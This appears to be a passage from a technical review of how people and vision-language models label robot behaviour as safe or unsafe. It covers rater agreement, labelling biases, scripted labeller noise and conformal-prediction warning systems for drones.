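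In *RoboTrustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied safety more directly. They gave seven video-generating models a starting image of a robot arm and an instruction. Some instructions were to damage the surroundings or attack a person. Three people then rated how far the robot in each video refused or weakened the dangerous action. A score of 1 meant that the robot fully carried out the attack or damage, 4 could mean that it picked up the object but did nothing harmful with it, and 5 meant that it refused or did something safe instead.

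The raters' agreement on this question was 0.614 by Kendall's rank correlation and 0.707 by Spearman's. Both measure how similarly two raters ranked the videos. If there were no tied scores, a Kendall value of 0.614 would mean that two raters put about 81 per cent of pairs of videos in the same order.

These rank correlations can't be read as kappas. A rater who always scores videos one point lower than a colleague still has a perfect rank correlation with them. But if a team counts scores of 3 or below as unsafe, the two will disagree about every video the colleague scores 4.

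Raters agreed more on this safety question than on any of the other 12 qualities Li and colleagues asked about. The rating sheet described what the robot had to do to earn each score, which probably helped. Agreement was by far the lowest on image quality, with a Kendall value of 0.123. Most videos scored well on it, so the scores varied little. The initial-state hazards similarly lacked variation because few of the clips were safe.

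### One person at different times

Two labellers may disagree because they have different standards, but a labeller who gives the same clip two different verdicts either has no fixed standard or applies one carelessly. This inconsistency matters a lot in robot learning, where many datasets come from a single labeller.

Some evidence that this happens comes from video games. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recordings of 50 people who had watched a program learn three games and rated it continuously from −1 to 1. Each person rated five minutes of bowling and ten minutes each of a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The researchers took moments of three images each, used an image-recognition network to measure how similar they looked, and plotted similar moments close together.

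The same person often gave very different ratings to moments that were next to each other on the plot. The pattern was clear in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek but weaker in bowling, where the picture changes little. Ji and Chen suggest that people raise their expectations as the program improves. In the treasure hunt, a viewer may rate the program well for exploring at first, then poorly for the same wandering later, once they expect progress.

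The plots don't prove this. Reducing complex images to two dimensions can place quite different moments next to each other. Three images also leave out what happened just before, which the viewer knew and may have taken into account. The researchers don't report how often people contradicted themselves, and people were rating performance live rather than judging finished recordings as safe or unsafe.

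To limit the problem, Ji and Chen compared only ratings that a person gave within the same five seconds. Ten consecutive ratings give 45 pairs, and the method treats two moments as equally good if their ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the range. When the feedback was of high quality, programs trained on these pairs did better than programs trained on the raw ratings. This may be because people's standards hold steady over a few seconds, but the method also gets more training examples from each rating, which may have helped.

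Rising expectations are a problem in safety labelling, although they are reasonable when someone is teaching a skill. A dumbbell that passes ten centimetres above a pair of glasses should get the same label on the first clip of the day and on the hundredth.

A team can check with little extra work whether a labeller's standard is drifting by mixing some clips back into the batch later, without saying which ones are repeats. Forty repeats would give a rough estimate. If 36 of the 40 verdicts matched, the labeller's true consistency could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 96 per cent. *SafeStage*, *ROBOGAZE*, Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues report agreement without such a test, so their results can't show how much of the disagreement between people comes from individual labellers being inconsistent.

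### AI models as substitute labellers

Human labelling is slow. Labelling 914 clips for *ROBOGAZE* took about 456 hours, including training, checking and a later audit. Vision-language models can label far more clips at a lower cost, so several teams have tested whether their labels match people's.

In one of these tests, *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of real rooms instead of video. It paired each photograph with an action that a robot might take, such as watering a plant above a power strip, and the judge had to say whether the action would be risky. Some photographs contained a hazard that the proposed action would not trigger. For example, moving the power strip counted as safe, although watering the plant did not.

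The table compares people with models in this test and in three others.

| Source | Question | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | How far did the video refuse or weaken a dangerous action? | Kendall rank correlation | 0.614 | 0.516 (GPT-5.4) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Which failures occurred in the run? | Percentage agreement | 92.5% | 82.2% (Gemini) |
| Choi and colleagues | Would this action be risky here? | Share matching the authors' labels | 85.6% | 55.5% (GPT-5.1) |
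| *ROBOGAZE* | Does the judge report no failure when there is none? | Share of failure-free clips passed | 93% | 17% with simple prompting, 85% with a multi-step system (averages of eight models) |

The rows use different measures, so the gaps in them can't be compared. GPT-5.4's apparently small gap from human raters in the first row is based on how videos are ordered, while GPT-5.1's apparently large gap in the third is based on counts of right and wrong answers.

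The two percentages from Zhao and colleagues may not be comparable. The human figure comes from two people who reviewed the same runs independently, but Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. The Gemini figure compares Gemini's labels with the human labels after a third person had resolved the differences between the two reviewers. It is the number of labels that Gemini and the people had in common, divided by the number that either used. If the people record a lost grip and a wrong final position, and Gemini records only the lost grip, the run scores 50 per cent.

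A run also scores 100 per cent if both sides record no failure. About 29 per cent of the fully annotated runs have no recorded failure. If the same share of the checked runs had none, and Gemini correctly recorded none for them, its average score on the remaining runs would be about 75 per cent. The labels cover mistakes of every kind, from picking up the wrong object to entering a forbidden area, so they don't show how well Gemini does on safety in particular.

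Zhao and colleagues then trained a smaller model on labels that Gemini had drafted and people had partly corrected. The model scored 0.94 out of 1 at predicting failure types, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. But the labels used to score it came from the same process, so repeating a Gemini mistake that nobody caught counts as a correct answer.

The results from Choi and colleagues are easier to interpret because four people and several models judged a balanced sample of cases. If half the cases were risky, chance agreement would be 50 per cent for any judge, and kappa would be about 0.71 for the people, 0.11 for GPT-5.1 and 0.03 for Qwen-3-VL-235B, which answered 51.5 per cent of cases correctly. These models date from 2025. The reference labels came from Choi and colleagues, so the people's score measures agreement with them, not with an independent record of accidents.

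The study also reports a kappa of 0.90 between GPT-4o and human annotators on whether a written description of a hazard was correct. This doesn't show that GPT-4o can judge from a picture whether an action is dangerous.

Most of the models' errors in this test were false alarms. Gemini-2.5-Pro called 83.3 per cent of the harmless cases risky. When it judged a robot's plans step by step in a simulator, it caught 88 per cent of the risky steps, but only 22 per cent of its warnings were correct. Models also tended to name hazards that are easy to see, such as fire or sharp edges, and to overlook crushing, contamination and chemicals.

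AI judges can also be too lenient. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged none of the unsafe kitchen runs. A team therefore can't assume that an AI judge will be cautious, and needs to measure misses and false alarms separately with its intended model, prompt and type of clip.

Changing how a model judges a video can greatly reduce false alarms. When prompted to reason step by step, the eight models in *ROBOGAZE* reported failures in 83 per cent of the clips that had none. The paper's multi-step system cut that rate to 15 per cent. It first works out what the task requires, then sends parts of the video to separate checks, and finally has a "critic" step reject claims that the video doesn't support. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eight models, the system's rate was 9 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for people.

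The critic also discards some real failures. With Gemma4-31B, the full system found 91 per cent of the severe failures and passed 86 per cent of the failure-free clips. Without the critic, it found 94 per cent of the severe failures but passed only 21 per cent of the failure-free clips. If people rewatched every flagged clip, removing the critic would help them catch a few more severe failures, but they would also have to rewatch most of the failure-free clips.

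Brief contacts and fine physical detail remain difficult for AI judges. In the study by Li and colleagues, the Kendall correlation for how naturally the robot arm touched the object was 0.231 between GPT-5.4 and people, compared with 0.412 among people. For realism, it was 0.168 compared with 0.487. The model saw 20 still frames from each five- or six-second video, about one every quarter of a second, so a short collision could fall between frames. On the long clips in *ROBOGAZE*, 16 evenly spaced frames missed 68 per cent of the failures that people had marked.

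Li and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than people on most questions, even where it ranked the video-generating models similarly. That makes it more useful for comparing robots than for deciding whether one is safe enough. Agreement between AI judges and people may keep improving. On the question about dangerous instructions, the correlation with human scores was 0.352 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.400 for GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, and 0.516 for the newer GPT-5.4.

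### Applying a rule and judging by one's own standard

People agree best when someone has told them what to look for and the video shows it clearly. The *SafeStage* reviewers had a written requirement, and the raters in the study by Li and colleagues had a description of each score. A team can reasonably rely on trained labellers to judge whether a robot moved a can before removing the bottle on top of it, provided two people label some of the clips as a check. It should expect less agreement about long clips, light contacts and degrees of severity.

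Agreement is lower when people have to predict harm without a rule for the particular case, as in the test with the plant and the power strip. Kappa in that test was about 0.71, which is well above chance but below the 0.91 in *SafeStage*. The 0.71 comes from only four people, and the difference could be due to the pictures, the questions or the reference labels as much as to the missing rule.

None of these comparisons had people judge, by their own standard, whether the robot's behaviour was acceptable. The drone labeller made that kind of judgement when choosing which flights to stop, and a restaurant guest would make it when deciding how close a robot waiter may come. Two people can disagree on such a judgement without either being wrong, since guests differ in how much room they want.

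A better test of a personal standard is whether the same person gives the same verdict again. The result depends as much on the choice of clips as on the number of repeats. Suppose a guest labels 100 clips of the robot waiter, calling half of them unsafe, and labels them again a month later. In 80 clips the robot passes either very close or very far away, and the guest gives the same answer both times. On the other 20, the guest has no firm view and answers at random. About 90 of the 100 verdicts will match, and kappa will be about 0.80. But a robot would need those 20 uncertain clips to learn exactly where the guest's limit lies.

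## What pushes the same clip from "safe" to "unsafe"?

Labellers change their verdicts most easily on borderline clips, such as the 20 on which the restaurant guest has no firm view. Some changes are random, but others follow a pattern, because people judge the same behaviour differently depending on how it turned out, what they saw beforehand and how fast the video plays. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with medical cases, X-rays, road videos or coloured dots, so it is more useful for identifying what might go wrong in robot labelling than for predicting the size of each effect.

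### Sensitivity and criterion

Two labellers may disagree because one is better at seeing danger, or because one needs more evidence before saying "unsafe". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, measures these differences separately. It assumes that every clip gives the labeller some impression of danger. This impression is stronger on average for unsafe clips, but some safe clips seem more dangerous than some unsafe ones. The labeller says "unsafe" when the impression passes their threshold.

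The calculation needs a hit rate, the share of unsafe clips that the labeller calls unsafe, and a false-alarm rate, the share of safe clips that the labeller calls unsafe. The function z turns each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28, while 20 and 10 per cent become −0.84 and −1.28. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are then:

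d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher d′ means the labeller is better at telling safe from unsafe. A positive c means the labeller leans towards "safe", and a negative c towards "unsafe".

Suppose one labeller has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, while another has rates of 80 and 10 per cent. Both have a d′ of about 2.12, so they are equally good at telling unsafe clips from safe ones, but c is −0.22 for the first and +0.22 for the second. If they form the same impression of every clip and differ only in their thresholds, they will disagree on 10 per cent of clips, and the first labeller will always be the one who says "unsafe" on those clips. If their impressions also vary independently, they will disagree on 26 per cent. Sharper video might raise both labellers' sensitivity, but they would still need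 to agree on a threshold.

The same formulas show that the *SafeStage* reviewers had little bias. Their miss and false-alarm rates, measured against the scoring software, give a d′ of about 3.65 and a c of about 0.10.

This calculation only works if someone knows which clips are really unsafe. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, could not use it because they asked people whether dots were blue or faces were threatening, and those questions have no objectively correct answer. They instead measured how often people said yes at each point on a scale from purple to blue, or from harmless to threatening. A team could do the same for the robot waiter by plotting the share of "unsafe" verdicts against passing distance. A shift in that curve would mean that the guest's threshold had changed.

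### Knowing how the run ended

People judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly, even if the person who made it could not have known that it would. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind decisions in 15 written medical cases, from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a good outcome.

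Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably hid part of the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings differed between endings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count, so telling labellers to ignore the ending is unlikely to be enough.

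Hindsight bias is a related error in judging probability. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by Fischhoff in which people who had learned how a story ended overestimated how likely that ending would seem to someone who did not know it.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can affect the same clip. Suppose two recordings of an arm carrying a dumbbell over a pair of glasses are identical until the last second, when the dumbbell slips in one of them. A labeller with hindsight bias would think the slip had been likely all along. A labeller with outcome bias might accept that it was unlikely and still call that run reckless but not the other.

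The ending of a clip can also be evidence of whether the behaviour was safe. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome may reveal something the judge did not otherwise know. For example, if an object slips, the labeller might learn that the robot's grip was weak, which the camera could not show directly. The labeller also has to see the ending if "unsafe" means that harm occurred.

For labels about risk, the obvious remedy is to cut the clip before the outcome. When Xiang and colleagues did this with driving videos, viewers rated the risk lower, so the ending affects judgements of video as well as of written cases. The lower ratings may not be more accurate, though, because a shortened clip also contains less information. A team could ask each labeller for one verdict before the ending and another after it, then compare the two to see how much the ending influenced them.

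### When unsafe runs become rare

As a policy improves, labellers see fewer unsafe runs, and people searching images are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005, and many later experiments have found the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on image search. People needed more evidence before reporting a rare target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true average may be lower.

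Professionals are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a single session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. They missed a much lower percentage of the cancers than the hospital's radiologists had during normal work.

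When danger is rare, labellers can make fewer errors by leaning towards "safe". Suppose a labeller has a d′ of 2.12 and 4 per cent of the clips are unsafe. With a neutral criterion of 0, the labeller would catch 86 per cent of the unsafe clips but mislabel 14 per cent of all clips, mostly through false alarms. Raising the criterion to about 1.5 minimises the error rate, at about 3 per cent, but the labeller then misses two-thirds of the unsafe clips. A team that considers a miss much worse than a false alarm should tell its labellers so.

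The experiments closest to robot labelling used dashcam videos. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) analysed five experiments in which people watched clips lasting a third of a second and said whether the driver had to react at once to avoid a collision. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in 50 per cent of clips in one session and 4 per cent in the other. A separate group of 48 drivers had rated how hazardous each clip was, from 0 to 1.

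When viewers learned after each answer whether they were right, a clip had to score 0.30 higher in the session with rare hazards for them to have a 50% chance of reporting a hazard. Even among the most dangerous quarter of hazards, they missed at least twice as large a share when hazards were rare. In an experiment with even rarer hazards, warning half the viewers about the effect beforehand made no difference.

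Some rare-target misses are hasty key presses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people searching images missed far fewer targets if they could correct their previous answer. With road videos, letting viewers change their answers seemed to help with the most dangerous clips, but the overall threshold still rose by 0.28. Robot labellers usually have more than a third of a second to watch, and an "undo" button is easy to add, but it would probably fix only part of the problem.

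Adding test items with known answers has worked better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in sets of 250 images, 10 per cent of which contained a T. Adding 50 images with feedback raised the share of Ts that people found without noticeably increasing false alarms. This worked about equally well whether the researchers scattered the extra images throughout the task or put them in one block. In the scattered version, every extra image contained a T.

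False alarms don't always stay low. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven experiments in which only one remedy helped people find rare targets. It was to include short periods when targets were common, and it also increased false alarms.

The test clips also need to resemble the real danger. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test images. By the same logic, test clips of a dumbbell passing over glasses might do little to help a labeller notice a bottle sliding off a shelf.

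### Why rarity can also make labellers stricter

Levari and colleagues found the opposite effect. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. For some of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the colour scale fell from 50 to 6 per cent. These students began to call some dots blue that they had not called blue earlier. The change was largest in the middle of the scale, where the dots were ambiguous.

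The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and when 84 students decided whether to allow proposed scientific studies. As threatening faces and unethical proposals became rarer, people flagged milder ones. In further tests with dots, telling people that blue dots would become less common did not prevent the change, and neither did asking them to be consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent people seems to have weakened the effect but did not remove it.

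If people become stricter about what they call unsafe, their labels could hide real progress. Suppose a guest at first calls a robot waiter unsafe when it comes within 0.6 metres, which happens on 30 per cent of its passes. After an update, it comes within 0.6 metres on only 10 per cent of passes and within 0.9 metres on 25 per cent. If the guest's limit has meanwhile risen to 0.9 metres, the share of passes labelled unsafe will fall only from 30 to 25 per cent.

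Feedback helps to explain why people can become either more or less willing to report something as it becomes rarer. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged coloured dots both with and without being told whether each answer was correct. As the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent in both conditions, people became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue when they received feedback and more willing when they didn't.

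The researchers suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady, but that feedback changes the information they rely on. Without feedback, they notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms, so they say it less.

In other tasks, removing feedback has weakened the tendency to miss rare targets but not reversed it. Song and Wolfe found that the threshold for road hazards still rose by 0.13 without feedback, compared with 0.30 with feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which tested experts and novices on identifying abnormal blood cells, found no significant shift in either group without feedback, according to the review by Caruso and colleagues. One possible reason is that people have a fairly fixed idea of what a collision or a diseased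 cell looks like, but can decide for themselves what counts as blue.

If that is right, labellers who apply a written rule about contact are more likely to miss rare violations, while those who judge by personal comfort are more likely to become stricter. None of these experiments used robot video, so a team would need to check which way its own labellers drift. Training may also matter. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with shapes, people who had feedback in the first half stayed cautious about the rare shape in the second half and did not widen their definition. Labellers who train with feedback on mostly safe clips might also stay too lenient afterwards.

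The simplest remedy for both effects is to keep the share of unsafe clips constant. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, people showed no drift when the share stayed the same. As a robot improves, a team can keep the share constant by adding old clips whose labels it already knows. If about 4 per cent of the new clips are unsafe and labellers are used to seeing 30 per cent, the team would need to add about 37 unsafe clips to every 100 new ones. Labelling the old clips again takes more work, but it also shows whether anyone's threshold has changed. The team needs to leave these clips out when it calculates how often the new policy is unsafe.

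### Playback speed, camera angle and clip order

Slow motion helps a labeller see a brief contact, but it may also change how serious the contact seems. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, football referees were more likely to choose a severe penalty when they watched a tackle in slow motion, especially if the tackle was high-impact. The paper suggests that slow motion makes a player seem to have had more time to think. At quarter speed, a robot's 0.2-second reaction would last 0.8 seconds on screen, and a labeller might decide that the robot should have stopped.

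However, *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found that elite officials saw no more intent in slow motion than at normal speed. The paper suggests that slow motion may even help them distinguish moderate offences from severe ones. The studies measured different things, so both results could be right. At the time, the rules for video referees allowed slow motion only for physical details such as the point of contact. Robot labellers could judge safety at normal speed and use slow motion only to check whether the robot touched something, though neither football study shows how well this would work for robots.

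A poor camera angle lowers labellers' sensitivity, and a stricter criterion cannot make up for that. With OpenAI's gripper, a stricter criterion would have led labellers to reject more real grasps along with the false ones. A second view would have helped them tell the two apart.

Earlier clips can influence later verdicts even after the mix of clips has changed. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that the effects of disease rarity and feedback persisted from one batch of images to the next. If labellers watch every clip from one policy before starting on another, they may therefore judge the second policy by a different standard. Mixing the clips at random spreads such effects across both policies but does not remove them from individual clips, so each labeller should get a different order.

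### The robot and the person judging it

Molan et al. and Howey et al. found that people see a robot as less safe when it moves faster or passes closer. A fast or nearby robot has less time to stop, so these reactions are not necessarily biases, but they are if the label is supposed to record only actual harm or a broken rule.

A robot's appearance would be a clearer source of bias, since two robots can look different and move identically. We can't tell from these studies how much appearance matters, because they varied how the robot moved but not how it looked. A team could test this in a simulator by replaying the same run with two robot bodies of the same size and showing each version to a different group of labellers. Any consistent difference between the two groups' labels would then come from the robot's appearance.

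The labeller's background could matter too. The drone labeller and most of the people in Woods and colleagues' comparison had technical backgrounds, and someone who had never seen a robot might judge the same clips differently. The evidence on bias is also culturally narrow. Levari and colleagues tested Harvard students, and Song and Wolfe's viewers lived in Canada, the United States or the United Kingdom, so the effects may be stronger or weaker elsewhere.

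### What simulated labellers leave out

Many robot-learning studies use a script instead of people to produce labels, and add errors to make the script more realistic. *B-Pref* (2021) introduced a widely used set of five errors for pairwise preferences, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapted them to binary labels. The 2026 study's 30 scripted users scored simulated walking and running robots from 0 to 1 on qualities such as stability and speed, and labelled a clip "good" if it scored above 0.5. The labels were not directly about safety, but a script could produce safe-or-unsafe labels in the same way.

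| Error | When comparing two clips | When labelling one clip | Lower and higher noise settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Prefers the better clip more reliably when the gap is large | Says "good" more often the higher the score | Steepness of 1 and 0.5 |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to later moments | Does the same | Weight falls by 10% and 15% with each step back in time |
| Mistake | Reverses the answer at random | Reverses the label at random | 10% and 20% chance |
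| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip is good enough | Drops the label at random | 10% and 25% chance |
| Equal | Calls two similar clips equal | Gives a halfway label near the threshold | Within 0.1 and 0.2 of the threshold |

For each label, the script picks one of the five errors at random and applies that error's rule. This changes 16 per cent of labels at the lower setting and 28 per cent at the higher one.

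In the binary version, the stochastic error labels every clip almost at random, although it is meant to imitate a person who is less certain near the threshold. At the lower noise setting, a clip with a perfect score of 1 gets the label "good" only 62 per cent of the time. Since the script applies this error to a fifth of the labels, it accounts for about half of all the changes at that setting. A real labeller would probably hesitate over borderline clips and almost never misjudge an obvious one.

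The myopic error comes closest to outcome bias. Each clip has 50 steps, and at the lower setting the last ten carry about 65 per cent of the weight, so a bad ending counts heavily. But this error only changes how much each moment contributes to the score, so it doesn't reproduce hindsight, in which the ending changes how risky the earlier moments seem.

The script also keeps every user's threshold at 0.5 from the first clip to the last, so it leaves out both effects of bad clips being rare, as well as the effects of clip order. It doesn't model playback speed either, or a camera angle that misleads every labeller in the same way.

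These omissions matter because random mistakes are easier to correct than a shift in one direction. Suppose a guest would call half of the robot waiter's passes at 0.8 metres unsafe, with a higher share for closer passes and a lower share for more distant ones. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels at random makes the change from safe to unsafe more gradual, but the halfway point stays at 0.8 metres, and an algorithm can still find it with enough labels. If the guest becomes stricter and the halfway point moves to 1.1 metres, the algorithm will find that distance instead, and more labels will only make its estimate of 1.1 metres more precise.

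Kim and colleagues found that their method's advantage over others largely persisted at both noise levels. They did not test it with users whose thresholds for "good" drift, though a script could simulate this by raising the threshold as bad clips become rarer.

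## How can a few dozen labels yield a warning system?

A warning system has to decide at every moment of a run whether the robot is close enough to danger to warrant a warning. Feldman and colleagues built such systems for drones from a few dozen stop labels each. Their software stores the states at which the labeller stopped a flight, and warns when the drone comes near any of them. Conformal prediction sets how close the drone must come to trigger a warning, so that on average the system misses no more than a chosen share of the flights the labeller would have stopped.

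Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already solved part of this problem in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They tuned alarms to miss at most a share ε of unsafe situations, using as few as 1/ε examples. Feldman and colleagues point out that this method needs an existing score for how safe a situation is. A team that relies on human labels usually has no such score and has to learn one from the same few examples.

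### From stop labels to a warning zone

The basic method has five steps:

1. Show runs to a labeller, who stops any run that becomes unsafe. From each of the N stopped runs, keep only the last state.
2. For each of these stop states, measure the distance to the nearest other stop state.
3. Sort the N distances from smallest to largest.
4. Choose ε, the highest acceptable miss rate, and calculate k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". The k-th distance in the sorted list is the radius r.
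5. While the robot runs, measure the distance from its current state to the nearest stop state, and warn if it is r or less.

Suppose a drone's state is how many metres it has drifted from its route. The labeller has stopped four flights, at 1.0, 1.2, 1.7 and 2.5 metres. The distances from each stop state to its nearest neighbour are 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres. If the team accepts a miss rate of 40 per cent, k is 5 × 0.6 = 3, and the third-smallest distance is 0.5 metres. The alarm therefore goes off within 0.5 metres of any stop state, which covers every drift from 0.5 to 3.0 metres.

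A lower miss rate requires a larger zone:

| Accepted miss rate (ε) | k | Radius (r) | Drifts that trigger a warning, in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.4, 1.5 to 1.9 and 2.3 to 2.7 |
| 40% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 3.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.3 |

The zone ends at 3.0 metres because the method assumes only that future stops will resemble past ones, not that danger grows with drift. A drone that has drifted by 4 metres is presumably in more trouble, but in practice it would already have set off the alarm on its way there.

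For a drone whose state is nine numbers, the zone is a set of nine-dimensional balls of equal size, one around each stop state. The team can use any distance formula. With the straight-line formula, for example, a difference of one metre in position counts as much as one metre per second in speed. A bad choice of formula causes more false alarms, but the limit on misses still holds.

### Using safe runs to reduce false alarms

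The zone from 0.5 to 3.0 metres might include many drifts that the labeller has seen and accepted, which would trigger false alarms. Feldman and colleagues reduce these by scoring each state by its distance to the nearest stop state minus its distance to the nearest safe state. A low score means the state is close to a past stop and far from anything the labeller accepted.

Suppose that safe flights drifted by anything up to 0.6 metres. The scores of the four stop states are then:

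| Stop state | Distance to nearest other stop state | Distance to nearest safe state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −1.1 |

The scores, from lowest to highest, are −1.1, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. With ε still at 40 per cent, the third score becomes the threshold, so the alarm goes off at −0.4 or below. A drift of 0.6 metres scores 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, so it no longer causes a warning. The zone now starts at 1.0 metre. It has no upper end because no safe flight had drifted that far.

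The limit on misses still holds, because subtracting the distance to a fixed set of safe states is just another way to measure closeness. The experiments used the squares of both distances. Squaring gives the zone flat sides instead of round ones, which later made it easier to steer a drone around the zone.

### Why the miss rate has a limit

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the stop states were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is true if each one comes independently from the same policy, in the same conditions, with the same labeller.

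When the labeller stops a fifth flight, each of the five stop states can be scored by its distance to the nearest of the other four. The fifth flight differs from the others only in coming last, so its score is equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest. The chance that it is among the three smallest is therefore at least three in five, or 60 per cent, which is what a miss rate of at most 40 per cent requires.

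This argument uses distances among all five states, but the alarm's radius comes from only the first four. The argument still holds, because adding a fifth state can shorten the distance from another state to its nearest neighbour but can't lengthen it. The nearest-neighbour distances among the first four, and so the radius, are therefore at least as large as the argument needs.

This observation makes the method practical for small datasets. Conformal methods that use every example both to learn and to set the threshold normally have to repeat the calculation for each new state. The common alternative, split conformal prediction, reserves some examples for the threshold, which leaves few to learn from when there are only 25. Feldman and colleagues proved that their alarm can use all its stop states for both purposes and still fix the radius in advance.

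The same limit applies to whole runs. If the labeller would stop a run, its last state is a stop state. An alarm that is silent throughout such a run is also silent at its last state, and that happens in at most a fraction ε of these runs. But a warning counts as successful here even if it comes at the moment the labeller would have stopped the run. To leave time to react, the labeller has to stop runs early, or the team has to store a slightly earlier state from each run.

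On average, a robot will become unsafe without warning in at most ε times the share of runs that become unsafe. If 52 per cent of runs become unsafe and ε is 10 per cent, that limit is 5.2 per cent of all runs.

### What the guarantee does not cover

A limit on misses does not limit false alarms, because an alarm that rings constantly has no misses. The number of false alarms depends on how well the chosen distance separates safe states from unsafe ones, which the team can only find out by testing.

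The guarantee also doesn't cover dangers that the labeller overlooks. Suppose a labeller stops 90 per cent of the dangerous flights and no others. An alarm with ε set to 10 per cent will catch, on average, at least 90 per cent of the flights the labeller stopped, so it is guaranteed to catch only 81 per cent of all the dangerous ones.

"On average" refers to all the datasets that the team might have collected. If 100 teams each gathered 30 stop states from the same labeller and set ε at 10 per cent, their miss rates would average 10 per cent or less, but some teams would miss more than 10 per cent. The known distribution of miss rates for split conformal prediction implies that, with 30 examples set aside, about 15 of the 100 teams would have a true miss rate above 15 per cent, and about four would have one above 20 per cent.

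The drone alarm builds on a different method, full conformal prediction, which doesn't set examples aside. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) proves that, without further assumptions, this method can't guarantee any particular miss rate for the one dataset a team has. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) proves a guarantee for stable algorithms, whose results barely change when one example changes.

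The negative result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the drone alarm is unreliable. Feldman and colleagues built 1,000 warning zones, each from 30 fresh stop states drawn at random by a computer. The miss rates varied but generally stayed near the target, and came closer to it with 60 and 120 stop states. Feldman and colleagues also proved that the average miss rate can't be far below ε. With 25 stop states, ε at 20 per cent and safe states included in the score, that average is between about 12 and 20 per cent.

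### How many stops an alarm needs

Because of how k is calculated, ε can't be lower than 1/(N + 1). With four stop states and ε at 10 per cent, for example, k would be 5, but there are only four distances. The minimum is about 3.8 per cent with 25 stop states and 2.2 per cent with 45, and a miss rate of 1 per cent requires 99.

Those 99 examples have to be unsafe runs, so the number of videos to label depends on how often runs are unsafe. At the gate, where the labeller stopped 22.5 per cent of flights, collecting 99 stops would take about 440 videos. For a policy that is unsafe in 1 per cent of runs, it would take about 9,900, and labellers tend to overlook unsafe runs when they are that rare.

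A mistaken stop also does more harm at the lowest settings. Suppose the labeller in the drift example presses the key by accident at 6.0 metres, which adds a fifth distance of 3.5 metres. With ε at 40 per cent, the radius grows from 0.5 to 0.8 metres. At the new minimum for ε, one in six, the radius is the largest distance in the list, 3.5 metres. The basic alarm would go off on every flight, even one that hadn't drifted. A team that wants a very low miss rate should therefore recheck its most isolated stop states before using them.

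### Tests on simulated drones

In the first test, Feldman and colleagues used a drone that flies by model predictive control. At each step, it plans 20 steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The researchers placed four obstacles in the room but left them out of the drone's planning, and it crashed in 52 per cent of flights. The simulator detected the crashes, so this test involved no human judgement.

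They fitted an alarm to 25 crashes and some safe flights, with ε at 20 per cent, and tried it on 50 new flights. The alarm went off often, and no flight ended in a collision. The guarantee would have allowed about five crashes without warning.

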